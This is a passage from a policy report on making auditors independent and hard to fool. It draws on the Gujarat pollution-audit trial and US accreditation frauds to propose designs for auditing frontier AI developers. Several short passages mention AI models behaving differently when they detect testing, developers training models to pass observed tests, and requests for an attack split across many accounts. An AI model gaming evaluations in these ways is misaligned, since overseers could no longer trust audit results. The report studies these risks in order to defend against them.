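- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lottery, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the typical cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
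- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees a plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Toward the end, the researchers sent the engineers to a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

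Under the old system, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very low reading from a dirty plant would have attracted attention. The new system cut such false passes by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of readings.

Six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system. The dirtiest plants made the biggest reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so these plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

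In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm reported more truthfully at plants assigned to it by lottery. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because back-checks do little if auditors still profit from a reputation for leniency, and a plant can get around central payment by paying the auditor extra on the side. They also found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

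### What carries over to a few AI developers

Central payment carries over to AI most easily. It works the same way for five companies as for 473, and it may matter more when there are few companies. An auditor with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income when one leaves, while an accreditor with 240 members loses 0.4 percent. The trial did not test who should fund the pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. A permanent scheme needs a lasting source of income that a displeased developer cannot cut off.

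A lottery needs several auditors who can do the same job. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, but Brundage and colleagues put the specialist workforce in AI at only a few hundred people, and the groups do different work. SecureBio assesses biological risks, for example, while Apollo Research focuses on deception by AI systems. If only one group is qualified for an audit, a lottery will always pick it. Until a second group is qualified, the body that assigns audits could pay one to assist the first and learn the job.

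Back-checks should be easier in one respect for AI models than for chimneys, because a second team can run the same test on a stored copy of the same model, whereas the air in a chimney changes between visits. But if both teams use the same bad test, their results will agree and the back-check won't expose the problem. An auditor whose pay depends on matching the second team also has little reason to look for a fault that nobody has thought of, so an AI scheme should pay auditors separately for finding serious faults that others missed.

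Repeated tests also help little with judgments about a company's management. Two competent auditors could read the same minutes and disagree about whether the safety team has real authority. Their disagreement is worth knowing about, but they have no measurement like a pollution reading to settle it.

The effect on pollution is the least certain to transfer to AI audits. Plants presumably cut emissions because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports and act on them, with penalties that went as far as cutting off a plant's electricity. An honest AI audit that goes only to the company's own board may not change what the company does.

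### Access, fees and the next job

AI assessors are currently funded by a mix of donations and payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. An assessor that refuses the payments still isn't independent, because it needs developers to give it access to their models. If it loses access to a company's next model, it has less to publish, which donors and potential employees will notice. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize future access.

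Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers in California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. A legal duty would stop a developer from refusing all auditors, but the developer could still drop a particular one. A contract covering every major release for three or four years would help prevent this, especially if the developer could end it early only for a cause that an outside body had accepted.

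In September 2026 several frontier companies called for evaluators to work inside them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out terms for such arrangements. Frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and publish what kind of access it has. Companies should also use several evaluators and let them disclose where they disagree, which would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly opinion.

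The forum is an association of evaluators, METR and Transluce among them, and it has also published detailed independence rules called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the rules leave large gaps:

- The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
- Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they assess, but nothing expressly bars the competitor from controlling them.
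- The treatment of family, friends and colleagues is too lenient.
- Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- The rules can't prevent a developer from using future access as leverage.

Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an imaginary evaluator who has all these problems at once, including a sister who works at the company and a job offer from it during the evaluation. Few real cases will be that bad, but the gap on job offers is serious in a field where developers are also the obvious next employers, and it is fairly easy to close. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The federal definition of a public member shows that a rule can cover close relatives without much difficulty.

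Donors' conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. A foundation that owns shares in AI companies gains when those companies do well, even if it never tries to influence the evaluator it funds. Disclosing these holdings would at least let readers judge the conflict for themselves.

Some critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that they have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has long been concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Such ties could make an evaluator too quick to see danger. This bias would not be capture, and cutting financial links to developers would not remove it on its own. Using evaluators with different backgrounds, as the open letter recommends, is a better answer.

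### What employees may tell an evaluator

An outside evaluator also depends on what a developer's employees are allowed to tell it. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs rules about who may share them, but enforcing those rules, even in good faith, could leave employees afraid to answer an evaluator's questions.

Most of the damage would be invisible, because an evaluator can't tell what staff have decided not to report. The safest remedy is to settle the rules before an audit begins. The contract could name the subjects that staff may discuss with the evaluator, provide a secure channel that bypasses their managers, and require disputes about a disclosure to go to an outside arbiter before anyone loses a job. Colleges are getting a milder version of this under the 2026 rule, which requires accreditors to have ways for staff and students to give input on whether a college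 meets the standards.

### Other ways to pay

In an appendix on the risks of letting the assessed company pay, Brundage and colleagues say the money could instead come from insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or a levy on the whole industry. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they recommend no model because they see so little evidence beyond the Gujarat trial.

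Veterans Education Success proposes that the Department of Education pay accreditors from general revenue. Accreditors would no longer depend on colleges' dues, but colleges could still switch accreditors. If the government paid a fee for each college, an accreditor would still earn more by attracting more colleges, and could still attract them by being lenient. Changing who pays accreditors is therefore incomplete without changing how they are chosen, as Duflo and colleagues' reasoning also implies.

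Two proposals for AI go further. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, funded by an opt-in industry fee. This is the closest AI proposal to the Gujarat design. Its weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so the company most in need of an audit may be the least willing to join. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund under independent management. Assessors would have to meet entry requirements, such as a record of testing AI systems for weaknesses.

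Most bills instead leave the choice to the developer. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by both AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), traces the spread of the IVO model of licensed private certifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs. California's SB 813 failed, but Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state can approve up to five IVOs. Under these frameworks, developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers, which the essay considers a key design flaw.

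LawAI's alternative is mandatory liability insurance. An insurer has its own money at stake in its assessment because it has to pay claims if it wrongly approves a dangerous system, whereas a certifier would keep its fee.

Insurance may also encourage safety measures that a developer would not pay for alone. In a separate post, the Institute for Law and AI compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the street gets much of that benefit, so it has more reason to invest.

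Supporters of IVOs have some answers. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* summarizes the case made by Fathom, the nonprofit behind the model legislation, that conventional regulation lacks the speed and technical skill that AI requires. Under Fathom's model, a certificate would create only a "rebuttable presumption" that a developer had taken proper care. An injured person could still prove otherwise in court, so a developer has some reason to avoid a certifier whose work would embarrass it there. Dean Ball's proposal to let the government revoke licenses adds a second reason.

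These constraints are real, but they mostly take effect after someone has been hurt. The Gujarat regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, but the threat did not keep them honest. IVO supporters could fix much of the flaw by letting the state assign the certifier while keeping the licenses and the legal benefit.

Insurance has a similar shopping problem. A developer will probably choose the cheapest policy, which may come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. That insurer will eventually lose money, but this could take a long time if the disaster is rare. An insurer also has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond the limit of its policy.

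Insurers may not yet know enough to do the job either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The market for cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security. Insurers would therefore need AI auditors before their own judgment could replace anyone else's, though they would have a reason to want those auditors to be accurate.

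*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research, with the developers' own money at stake. Dattani works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the idea. Veterans Education Success makes a similar proposal for colleges, in which each member of an accreditor would help cover losses on loans to students at the other members. Either plan would give members a reason to worry about a reckless peer. But with only a handful of developers, one disaster could exhaust the fund, and incumbents who set the terms of insurance could easily keep newcomers out.

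| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| College accreditation | College | College, through dues and fees | Leniency can attract members |
| Veterans Education Success | College | Federal government | Accreditors still want more colleges |
| Typical IVO bill | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | One lost client can cost a large share of income |
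| Gujarat trial | Lottery | Central pool | Needs several able auditors and results that others can check |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federal clearinghouse | Opt-in industry fee | Reluctant developers can stay out |
| AI Frontiers | Insurer | Insurer, out of developers' premiums | Little data on rare disasters |
| Dattani | Mutual insurer | Developers jointly | The assessed companies own the assessor |

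For frontier AI, the most promising approach combines a compulsory levy with a public body that assigns auditors from everyone qualified to assess a given risk. The cost should not be an obstacle. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff, has a budget of £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Five developers could fund an institution of that size for about £13 million each a year.

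The public body could come under political pressure, like the pressure that critics of accreditors fear from the Department of Education, so a statute should fix the levy and the method of assigning auditors. Developers would also need some protection from a careless or hostile auditor. A developer could challenge an assignment by stating a conflict of interest, but would have no say in choosing the replacement. The challenge and the decision would both be made public.

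## Collecting evidence that the assessed organization cannot fake

An auditor who owes a developer nothing can still be fooled. Accreditors have relied heavily on reports that colleges write, visits that colleges host and students whom colleges introduce, and a dishonest college can tamper with all of these. Deception can also come from someone other than the college. Four frauds have troubled higher education:

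- A college deceives its accreditor.
- Applicants deceive the college.
- A fake accreditor sells approval.
- A real assessor signs without checking.

A check that stops one kind of fraud may not stop another. For example, an accreditor could inspect a college every week and still miss an applicant using a stolen identity.

### False job figures at Heald College

In April 2015 the Department of Education fined Corinthian's Heald College almost $30 million after finding 947 misstated job placement rates. The false rates had misled both students and accreditors. Heald had paid temporary employment agencies to hire its graduates for jobs on its own campuses, and some of those jobs lasted only two days. One campus counted an accounting graduate as working in her field because of a Taco Bell job she had started years before graduating.

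To find this, an accreditor would have had to ask for the names of the graduates counted in a rate, pick twenty and phone their employers, because nobody could have found it from the rates alone.

### Reagan National University

Reagan National University, in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, is the better-known case, though it is less clear what it proves. It opened in 2010 and applied to ACICS in 2016, when it had about 50 students. The U.S. Department of Education (2021) reconstructed the later events in its decision to end ACICS's recognition.

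Five ACICS evaluators spent two days at the university in February 2017. The university said it taught by distance education, but the team thought its courses were closer to independent study. They listed 16 failures to meet the standards. They also wrote that they couldn't open any instructional materials and that students had no textbooks, but they left both problems off the list. The records they reviewed showed no withdrawals and no students falling short academically, which should have made them suspicious. ACICS put off its decision twice, then accredited the university for two years with some of the problems still unsolved.

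A second team of five visited the university in October 2019. It reported watching classes and talking to students and faculty, and it found 28 failures. ACICS's rules required the university to supervise a survey of at least 10 percent of its students. Three of its 70 students returned the form. ACICS argued that the rule only required it to hand out enough forms. Department staff pointed out that a survey with no replies would then have complied.

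In December ACICS ordered the university to show why it should stay accredited, with a response due in April. Before that deadline, a *USA Today* reporter visited twice and found the place closed. Nonprofit Quarterly described dark offices, one mostly empty of furniture. After the reporter contacted ACICS, it sent one person to make an unannounced visit on February 8, 2020. That person found a campus that looked abandoned, and the university gave up its accreditation the same day.

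The department concluded that ACICS had failed to gather enough evidence that the university's students were real, not that the university had invented them. ACICS maintained that its team had met students and had no reason to doubt them. The university never took part in Title IV, so inventing students would not have brought it federal aid, and it may have been just a tiny, failing school. Two visits and ten evaluators should have been enough to establish whether the students were real.

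ACICS's own 10 percent rule implied a sample of seven from the full list of 70 students. Suppose an evaluator had picked seven names at random and tracked each one down. If half the students on the list had been fake, the chance that all seven were real would have been about 0.6 percent. If a tenth had been fake, it would have been 46 percent. A small sample can expose a sham college, but it could easily miss one that pads its enrollment a little. The evaluator also has to choose the names, find contact details that the college did not supply, and keep looking when a student doesn't reply.

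### GAO's undercover students

Visiting teams also rarely see how a college treats an online student who does bad work. GAO had investigators enroll as such students to find out. GAO's *For-Profit Schools* (2011) describes how they applied under invented identities to online programs at 15 for-profit colleges. These were the five largest, one that had attracted specific allegations, and nine from a random sample of campuses, subject to practical limits such as the need for short terms and early start dates. Each applicant submitted a fake high school diploma, either from home schooling or from a closed school.

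Twelve of the 15 got in. Two colleges rejected the diplomas, and a third let the student begin but withdrew its acceptance after a week. GAO did not name the colleges, but the University of Phoenix told Inside Higher Ed that it was one of the three.

The 12 students then did badly on purpose for about a term each. They skipped classes, left out assignments, gave wrong answers and copied from websites. They took 31 classes, at an average cost of $1,287. Instructors' responses varied a great deal:

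| What the student did | What the college did |
|---|---|
| Sent photos of celebrities and politicians in place of exam answers | Passed the student with a C-minus |
| Submitted a résumé from the internet with someone else's name on it | Gave full credit |
| Kept copying after the instructor had noticed | Failed the student but took no disciplinary action, although its policy was removal for a second offense |
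| Failed two multiple-choice quizzes | Told the student to note down the correct answers and take the quizzes again |
| Logged in but stopped handing in work | Tried email and phone, offered help, then locked the student out |
| Scored below 65 percent in the first five weeks | Expelled the student, as its policy required |

GAO judged that 8 of the 15 colleges appeared to follow their policies on cheating and grading, and the federal rules on counseling borrowers who leave. At the other 7, some staff followed the rules and others did not. Instructors at two colleges did not remove the student for repeated plagiarism, instructors at four broke grading standards, and three colleges failed to give the required loan counseling. Some colleges had more than one of these problems.

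The count of eight colleges without problems overstates how well the colleges did. It includes the three that turned the applicant away, so only five of the 12 that taught a fake student had no problems. The count also left out whether a college had accepted a fake diploma.

GAO warned that its results could not be generalized to other students at these colleges or to other colleges. It had tested each college once, and some colleges might have guessed that the students were undercover. Quoting "7 of 15" as a national failure rate misuses the study. But all 15 colleges participated in Title IV, so an accreditor had approved each of them, and GAO found things in a single undercover term that a college's self-study was unlikely to mention.

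The colleges' defenders had another reason to be skeptical. In August 2010, Kutz (2010) told a Senate committee in *For-Profit Colleges* that 15 for-profit colleges had recruited undercover applicants deceptively and, in some cases, encouraged them to commit fraud. GAO reissued the testimony that November. Youth Today's *News Briefs* (2010) counted eight revisions to the testimony's examples and noted that several changed the tenor of conversations between applicants and college staff. GAO (2011) said its internal inspection had found no bias, but admitted that weaknesses in process, supervision and analysis had led to errors and missing context. It stood by the testimony's overall message.

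CNN reported that an industry group sued GAO, claiming that the original testimony had reduced the value of for-profit colleges by almost $4.4 billion. GAO replaced the unit's staff in March 2011, partway through the online test.

Undercover testers have unusual power over what gets reported, because nobody else was there. They need to keep complete recordings, and someone outside the team should compare the draft report with those recordings before publication. An AI evaluator who publishes three alarming lines from a long chatbot conversation needs the same check.

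### How one person can be fifty students

GAO's fictitious students also qualified for federal loans, and ten of them received loan payments. Criminals had already noticed the opportunity.

Teaching on campus incidentally checks students' identities. Students have to attend in person, and an instructor who sees the same person using three names will probably ask why. One person also can't sit in twenty classrooms at once. When teaching moved online, one person could apply, enroll and attend from home under any number of names.

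The government sends a student's aid to the college, which takes its tuition and passes on the rest to the student for books and living costs. Colleges with low tuition are therefore the best targets for fraud, because they pass on more of the aid. If a community college charges $700 for a term and a student has a $3,700 grant, the student receives $3,000. A fraud ring with 50 identities could collect $150,000 and would have to do only enough coursework to look enrolled until the payments arrived.

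The department's inspector general described these rings in a 2011 report on distance education. Some recruited "straw students," who lent their names for a share of the money, and others stole identities. By August 2011, the office had opened about 100 investigations, and prosecutors had won convictions against 215 people from 42 rings. In a 2013 follow-up, the office put the probable loss from 2009 to 2012 at more than $187 million.

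Congress had by then required colleges to check that the student who registers for an online course is the one who does the work. A college could satisfy this with a secure login. But a password only shows that the same person keeps coming back, so it can't detect a thief who enrolled under someone else's name.

From 2013 the department also flagged applicants with suspicious enrollment histories, such as receiving aid from several colleges in a short time. Applicants using stolen identities with no enrollment history could get past this check. In one Detroit case, the U.S. Department of Justice announced a guilty plea in a scheme that had used more than 1,000 fake students over a decade.

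The pandemic brought many more classes online, and officials relaxed identity checks. Colleges now call fake enrollees "ghost students." *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) reports that 31.4 percent of applications to California's community colleges in 2024 were fraudulent. The colleges lost about $10 million in federal money and $3 million in state money. They evidently stopped most of the ghost students before paying them, but staff still had to sort through the applications, and real students had to compete with fake ones for places in classes.

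The current administration blames its predecessor, which it says required fewer than 1 percent of aid applicants to verify their identity. That account omits the inspector general's warnings from a decade earlier, but 1 percent is very little checking regardless of who was responsible.

In 2025 the U.S. Department of Education began requiring certain first-time applicants for student aid to prove who they were. In April 2026 it began scoring every applicant for fraud risk as part of the aid application. Those who score too high have to show government identification before they can get any money. Congress is considering a bill to make identity checks permanent.

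The latest official figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $130 million | Thefts the FBI knew about in November 2026, through 830,000 fraudulent accounts |
| About $200 million | Investigators' estimate of the total stolen, as of October 2026 |
| More than $1 billion | Fraud the department says it prevented in 2025 |

The FBI figures come from ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026), and the investigators' estimate from The College Fix's *Justice Department arrests 5 ‘ghost student’ scammers after millions stolen* (2026). The FBI's total averages about $157 an account, so most of the accounts probably never produced a payment. Officials told ABC News that the fraud costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests the known thefts are a minimum. The U.S. Department of Education's (2025)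 $1 billion figure is the least certain, because it depends on guessing what would have happened without the checks. Some people who gave up when asked for identification may have been real students without the right documents.

Controls don't always detect misconduct. In one of the five cases that prosecutors announced in October 2026, court records show that the defendant's roommate reported him after the defendant allegedly tried to recruit the roommate. The defendant has pleaded not guilty.

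AI developers face a similar problem when they limit a powerful model to approved customers. A hacker could pose as a security company, or open fifty accounts and use each to request a harmless-looking piece of an attack. To test the approval process, an auditor should invent a company and apply, as GAO did with its diplomas. The developer's lawyers would need to agree in advance, but the staff who approve customers shouldn't know the date of the test or the name of the invented company.

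### Accreditors that exist only as websites

In May 2015 *The New York Times* reported that Axact, a software company in Karachi, was behind hundreds of websites for universities that did not exist. Axact had also invented accrediting agencies to vouch for them. A customer who checked a university's accreditor could find a respectable-looking site with a seal and a list of approved members. Umair Hamid, an Axact executive, pleaded guilty to fraud in New York in 2017 and was sentenced to 21 months in prison. Prosecutors said the scheme took in about $140 million.

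Anyone can call an organization an accreditor, so the only reliable way to check a college's accreditation is to start from the department's list of recognized accreditors and the colleges they approve. Links from the college's own site are not reliable evidence, because the same people may have built the accreditor's site too.

Fakes have become easier to make. Campus Reform's *Department of Education stopped $1 billion in student aid fraud* describes a new Education Department webpage that lists AI-generated sites impersonating real colleges, some with chatbots that collect applicants' personal information. The list helps only people who encounter a known scam, whereas a register of valid approvals also protects people from fakes that nobody has reported yet.

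An AI certificate would be just as easy to forge, and harder for a customer to question, since few people could name a legitimate AI auditor. A licensing body should open its register on the day it licenses its first auditor, before forged certificates become common.

### Signing without checking

A register of assessors can't prevent a registered assessor from faking its work. The accounting firm BF Borgers was registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the body that Brundage and colleagues take as a model for supervising AI auditors. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission barred the firm from auditing listed companies. More than 1,500 filings had relied on its work. According to the commission, staff copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and passed them off as new. Some papers recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm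 and its owner agreed to pay $14 million.

College accreditation has produced milder examples. In 2019, state regulators found serious problems with online teaching at Virginia International University that ACICS had missed, and they alleged rampant plagiarism, according to Higher Ed Dive. When ACICS learned of the state's audit, it decided to wait for the final report instead of starting its own inquiry. No one has shown that ACICS faked anything in this case, but students who relied on its approval got little independent checking.

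Audits of software companies have a similar problem. Business customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how the supplier protects data. Many suppliers now buy tools that gather the evidence and draft much of the paperwork. These tools save work, but they leave the accountant with a nearly finished report and little reason to question it.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that a compliance start-up had given hundreds of customers reports whose conclusions were written before any auditor had looked at the evidence. The start-up denied this and said that independent auditors issued the reports. A large customer could check for this problem by comparing twenty suppliers' reports and asking the auditor about any finding that appears word for word in all of them, although a template can also make honest reports look alike.

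AI auditors will be tempted in the same way, since a language model can write a convincing account of tests that nobody ran. Their supervisors should ask for the raw results as well as the report, and have a second team repeat some of the tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

### Which system did the auditor test?

An honest auditor can also run real tests on the wrong system. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. Developers could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd when the site added it. Meta had described the leaderboard version as experimental, but many people who saw the ranking must have thought it applied to the model they could download.

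Configuration drift can cause the same mismatch after an audit. A company might start sending some users to a cheaper model at busy times, and the audit report would still accurately describe the audited model but not the one those users get. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Brundage and colleagues suggest developing a statistical signature of the audited model. An auditor could send the same few thousand questions to the audited copy and to the public service and compare the patterns in the answers. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the company should explain why. The auditor should use ordinary accounts that the company can't link to the audit. Otherwise, the company could send the auditor to the audited version and everyone else to another.

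This is one of the methods that separate the second of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from the first:

| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, through a programming interface; written statements; a few internal documents | Runs its own tests, tries to get past safeguards, interviews key staff | Deliberate concealment, and practices that differ from the documents |
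| AAL-2, at least several months | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, past incidents, the system with safeguards removed | Repeats some of the company's tests, compares audited and deployed models, interviews staff across departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine anything | Monitors systems continuously and reviews major decisions as they happen | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
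| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records of the whole infrastructure, and its physical sites at short notice | Uses several independent teams, inspects without warning, tests hardware, offers rewards to whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues guess that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, with the top two levels costing several million dollars a year. Even the highest of these rough estimates is small compared with what a frontier developer spends on computing. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

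ACICS's visits to Reagan National would have ranked near the bottom of this scale. The university knew when the evaluators were coming, and it ran the student survey itself. An AAL-2 audit could repeat that mistake if the company chooses which logs go into the sample. Brundage and colleagues discuss random sampling of logs mainly as a safeguard for the highest levels, and they include unannounced inspections only at AAL-4. There is no good reason to reserve the simplest versions of these checks for those levels. ACICS needed only one person and one day to discover that a campus was empty, and an AI auditor can test a public service without notice.

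Deeper access creates risks for the developer, since the auditor may see trade secrets or files worth stealing. The paper proposes a secure environment where auditors can run tests and inspect material without taking it away. The developer must also be unable to watch the tests, or it could train its next model to pass them.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it. Financial auditors already do something similar when a client withholds records. ACICS did roughly the opposite when it argued that 67 missing replies to its survey were no reason for doubt.

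### A check for each fraud

| Fraud | Check | For a college | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessed organization deceives the assessor | Unannounced sampling | The accreditor picks students from the full list, contacts them itself and sometimes visits without warning | The auditor picks the log entries and tests the public service from accounts the company can't recognize |
| The assessed organization deceives the assessor | Direct data access | The accreditor gets earnings from wage records and confirms a sample of jobs with employers | The auditor reads logs and computing records at their source, not in a company summary |
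| Applicants or users deceive the organization | Identity verification | The student shows government identification before any aid goes out | The developer verifies customers for restricted models, and the auditor tries to get in under an invented name |
| A fake assessor sells approval | Public register of valid certificates | Students start from the government's list of recognized accreditors | The register gives the auditor's license, the exact system and version, the scope and the expiry date |
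| A real assessor signs without checking | Repeat audits | A second team repeats a random share of interviews and employer calls | A second team reruns a random share of tests and compares the raw results with the report |

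## Deciding which changes need a new review

Even an honest and thorough review goes out of date. Between full visits, a college will start programs, drop others and perhaps change owners. Its accreditor can't review every change, and most don't matter, so it needs a way to pick out the ones that do.

### What a college must ask about and what it must report

Under the rules in force until July 2027, a college needs its accreditor's approval before its accreditation covers a "substantive" change. The accreditor has to make sure that the college can still meet the standards afterward. The changes on the federal list include:

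- a new owner or a substantially different mission
- a new program that departs significantly from what the college taught, or how it taught, at its last evaluation
- the first graduate programs at an undergraduate college
- a new branch campus
- a contract under which a company outside the federal aid system teaches between 25 and 50 percent of a program.

A college's first online degree goes to the accreditor because of the words about how a college teaches. Dowd adds in *Substantive Changes and Other Reporting Requirements* that the accreditor must evaluate whether the college has the capacity to teach well in the new format.

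For a few other changes, a college in good standing only has to send a report within 30 days. These include moving an existing program online and changing a quarter or more of a program's hours or content. The regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, counts the "aggregate change" since the accreditor's last review, so a college that replaces a tenth of a program each year has to report in the third year.

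A college needs approval even for these changes if it is on probation, if its accreditor has acted against it in the past three academic years, or if the Department of Education has certified it for aid only provisionally. This is a sensible way to ration attention, because a college that is already failing a standard is more likely to handle a big change badly.

The text in the Federal Register gives accreditors 90 days, or 180 in significant circumstances, to decide on the outsourcing contracts in the last item above. It sets no number of days for other requests, although Penn Hill Group's summary describes the same limits as a general duty.

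### What the 2026 rule keeps and drops

These are the main differences in the August wording, which the final rule kept in substance, according to Spitalniak:

| Change at a college | Until July 2027 | From July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New program with a significantly different subject or method of delivery | Approval | Approval |
| Existing program moves to a different method of delivery | Report, or approval if the college is in trouble | Nothing |
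| A quarter or more of a program changes, counting all changes since the last review | Report, or approval if the college is in trouble | Nothing |
| Substantial increase in the credits awarded | Approval | Report, or approval if the college is in trouble |
| New way of measuring students' progress | Approval | Report, or approval if the college is in trouble |
| New owner | Approval | Approval if control changes |
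| Outside company teaches 25 to 50 percent of a program | Approval | Approval |

These are federal minimums, and an accreditor can ask for more. But an accreditor that keeps the old requirements may look slow and expensive next to one that drops them, just as colleges are getting more freedom to switch accreditors.

The rules for online teaching are odd. A college that creates its first online master's degree in accounting will still need approval. If it already teaches that degree on campus and moves the whole program online, the federal rule will no longer require it even to tell its accreditor. Students may get the same online courses from the same instructors in both cases. An accreditor could close the gap by treating a converted program as a new one, and some probably will.

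The department says it wants to reduce "wait time for approvals" when colleges try new ways to deliver instruction. But a college in good standing could already move an existing program online without waiting, as long as it reported the move. Only colleges in trouble had to wait for approval, so they get most of the new freedom. The department could easily have dropped the reporting requirement for colleges in good standing and kept the approval requirement for the others.

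From July 2027, a college in good standing can raise the credits it awards and report the increase up to a month later. This change is also hard to reconcile with the American InterContinental University case, in which the inspector general faulted an accreditor for accepting inflated credits.

Accreditors will also check less for themselves. They will no longer have to visit a sample of a college's additional teaching sites. They used to judge whether a college had the staff and money to run a new site, but the college will now document this itself.

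When the department last loosened these rules, it conceded in the Federal Register's *Student Assistance General Provisions, the Secretary's Recognition of Accrediting Agencies* (2019) that some accreditors might not use the time saved on paperwork for more oversight, and that others might lower their standards. It relied on its own supervision of accreditors to prevent this. The 2026 rule also loosens that supervision, at least for small accreditors.

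Federal rules still require each accreditor to define when a college's changes are extensive enough to need a complete new evaluation. With the 25 percent trigger gone, this requirement is the main federal protection against many small changes adding up to a different college, but each accreditor can set the threshold wherever it likes. Dowd (2026), who follows the subject for WCET, sensibly advised colleges in August to wait for their accreditors' requirements before redesigning anything.

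### Half of what?

"Significant departure" is vague, so the department has tried to set a numerical threshold for it. After Congress lifted the caps on online teaching in 2006, the department issued guidance requiring accreditors to review a college when at least half its courses were online, or when at least half its students took an online course. The threshold resembled the 1992 limits, but crossing it led to a review rather than the loss of aid. The department rescinded the guidance in 2021 and restored the threshold in 2023, as the pandemic waivers ended.

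The threshold's number has attracted more attention than what it measures. Suppose 1,000 students at a college each take ten courses. If 500 of them take one course online, the college meets the student threshold, although only 5 percent of its course enrollments are online. If 400 students at another college of the same size take all ten of their courses online and the rest take none, that college is well below the threshold, although 40 percent of its enrollments are online and 400 people will earn a degree without entering a classroom.

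| | First college | Second college |
|---|---|---|
| Students taking any online course | 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Online course enrollments | 500 of 10,000 | 4,000 of 10,000 |
| Students studying entirely online | 0 | 400 |
| Meets the student threshold | Yes | No |

Counting courses doesn't reliably fix this. If the second college lists 200 courses and teaches 40 of them online in very large sections, only a fifth of its courses are online.

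The student measure made more sense in 2006, when a student who took one online course often took many. By fall 2022, slightly more than half of all American students were taking at least one, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. A threshold that a typical college meets doesn't help an accreditor decide where to look. It also triggers only one review, so a college that has passed its review at 50 percent can go to 100 percent without another.

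The number of students who study entirely online would be a better measure, because those students depend completely on the online teaching and support. An accreditor could review a college when that number first passes a few hundred, and again each time it doubles. Small and large colleges would then get the same attention when they put the same number of students at risk.

The new rule keeps the phrase about significant departures but omits the 50 percent threshold. Whether the threshold applies after July 2027 will therefore depend on guidance that the department has already reversed once. This makes it hard for a college to plan a five-year move online, which is a good reason to put such numbers in the rule itself.

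### How a small Iowa college became Ashford University

In March 2005 Bridgepoint Education, a start-up, bought the Franciscan University of the Prairies, a struggling Catholic college in Clinton, Iowa, with a little over 300 students. The Higher Learning Commission had accredited the college since 1950, and that accreditation gave it access to Title IV aid. A new college would have needed years to get both.

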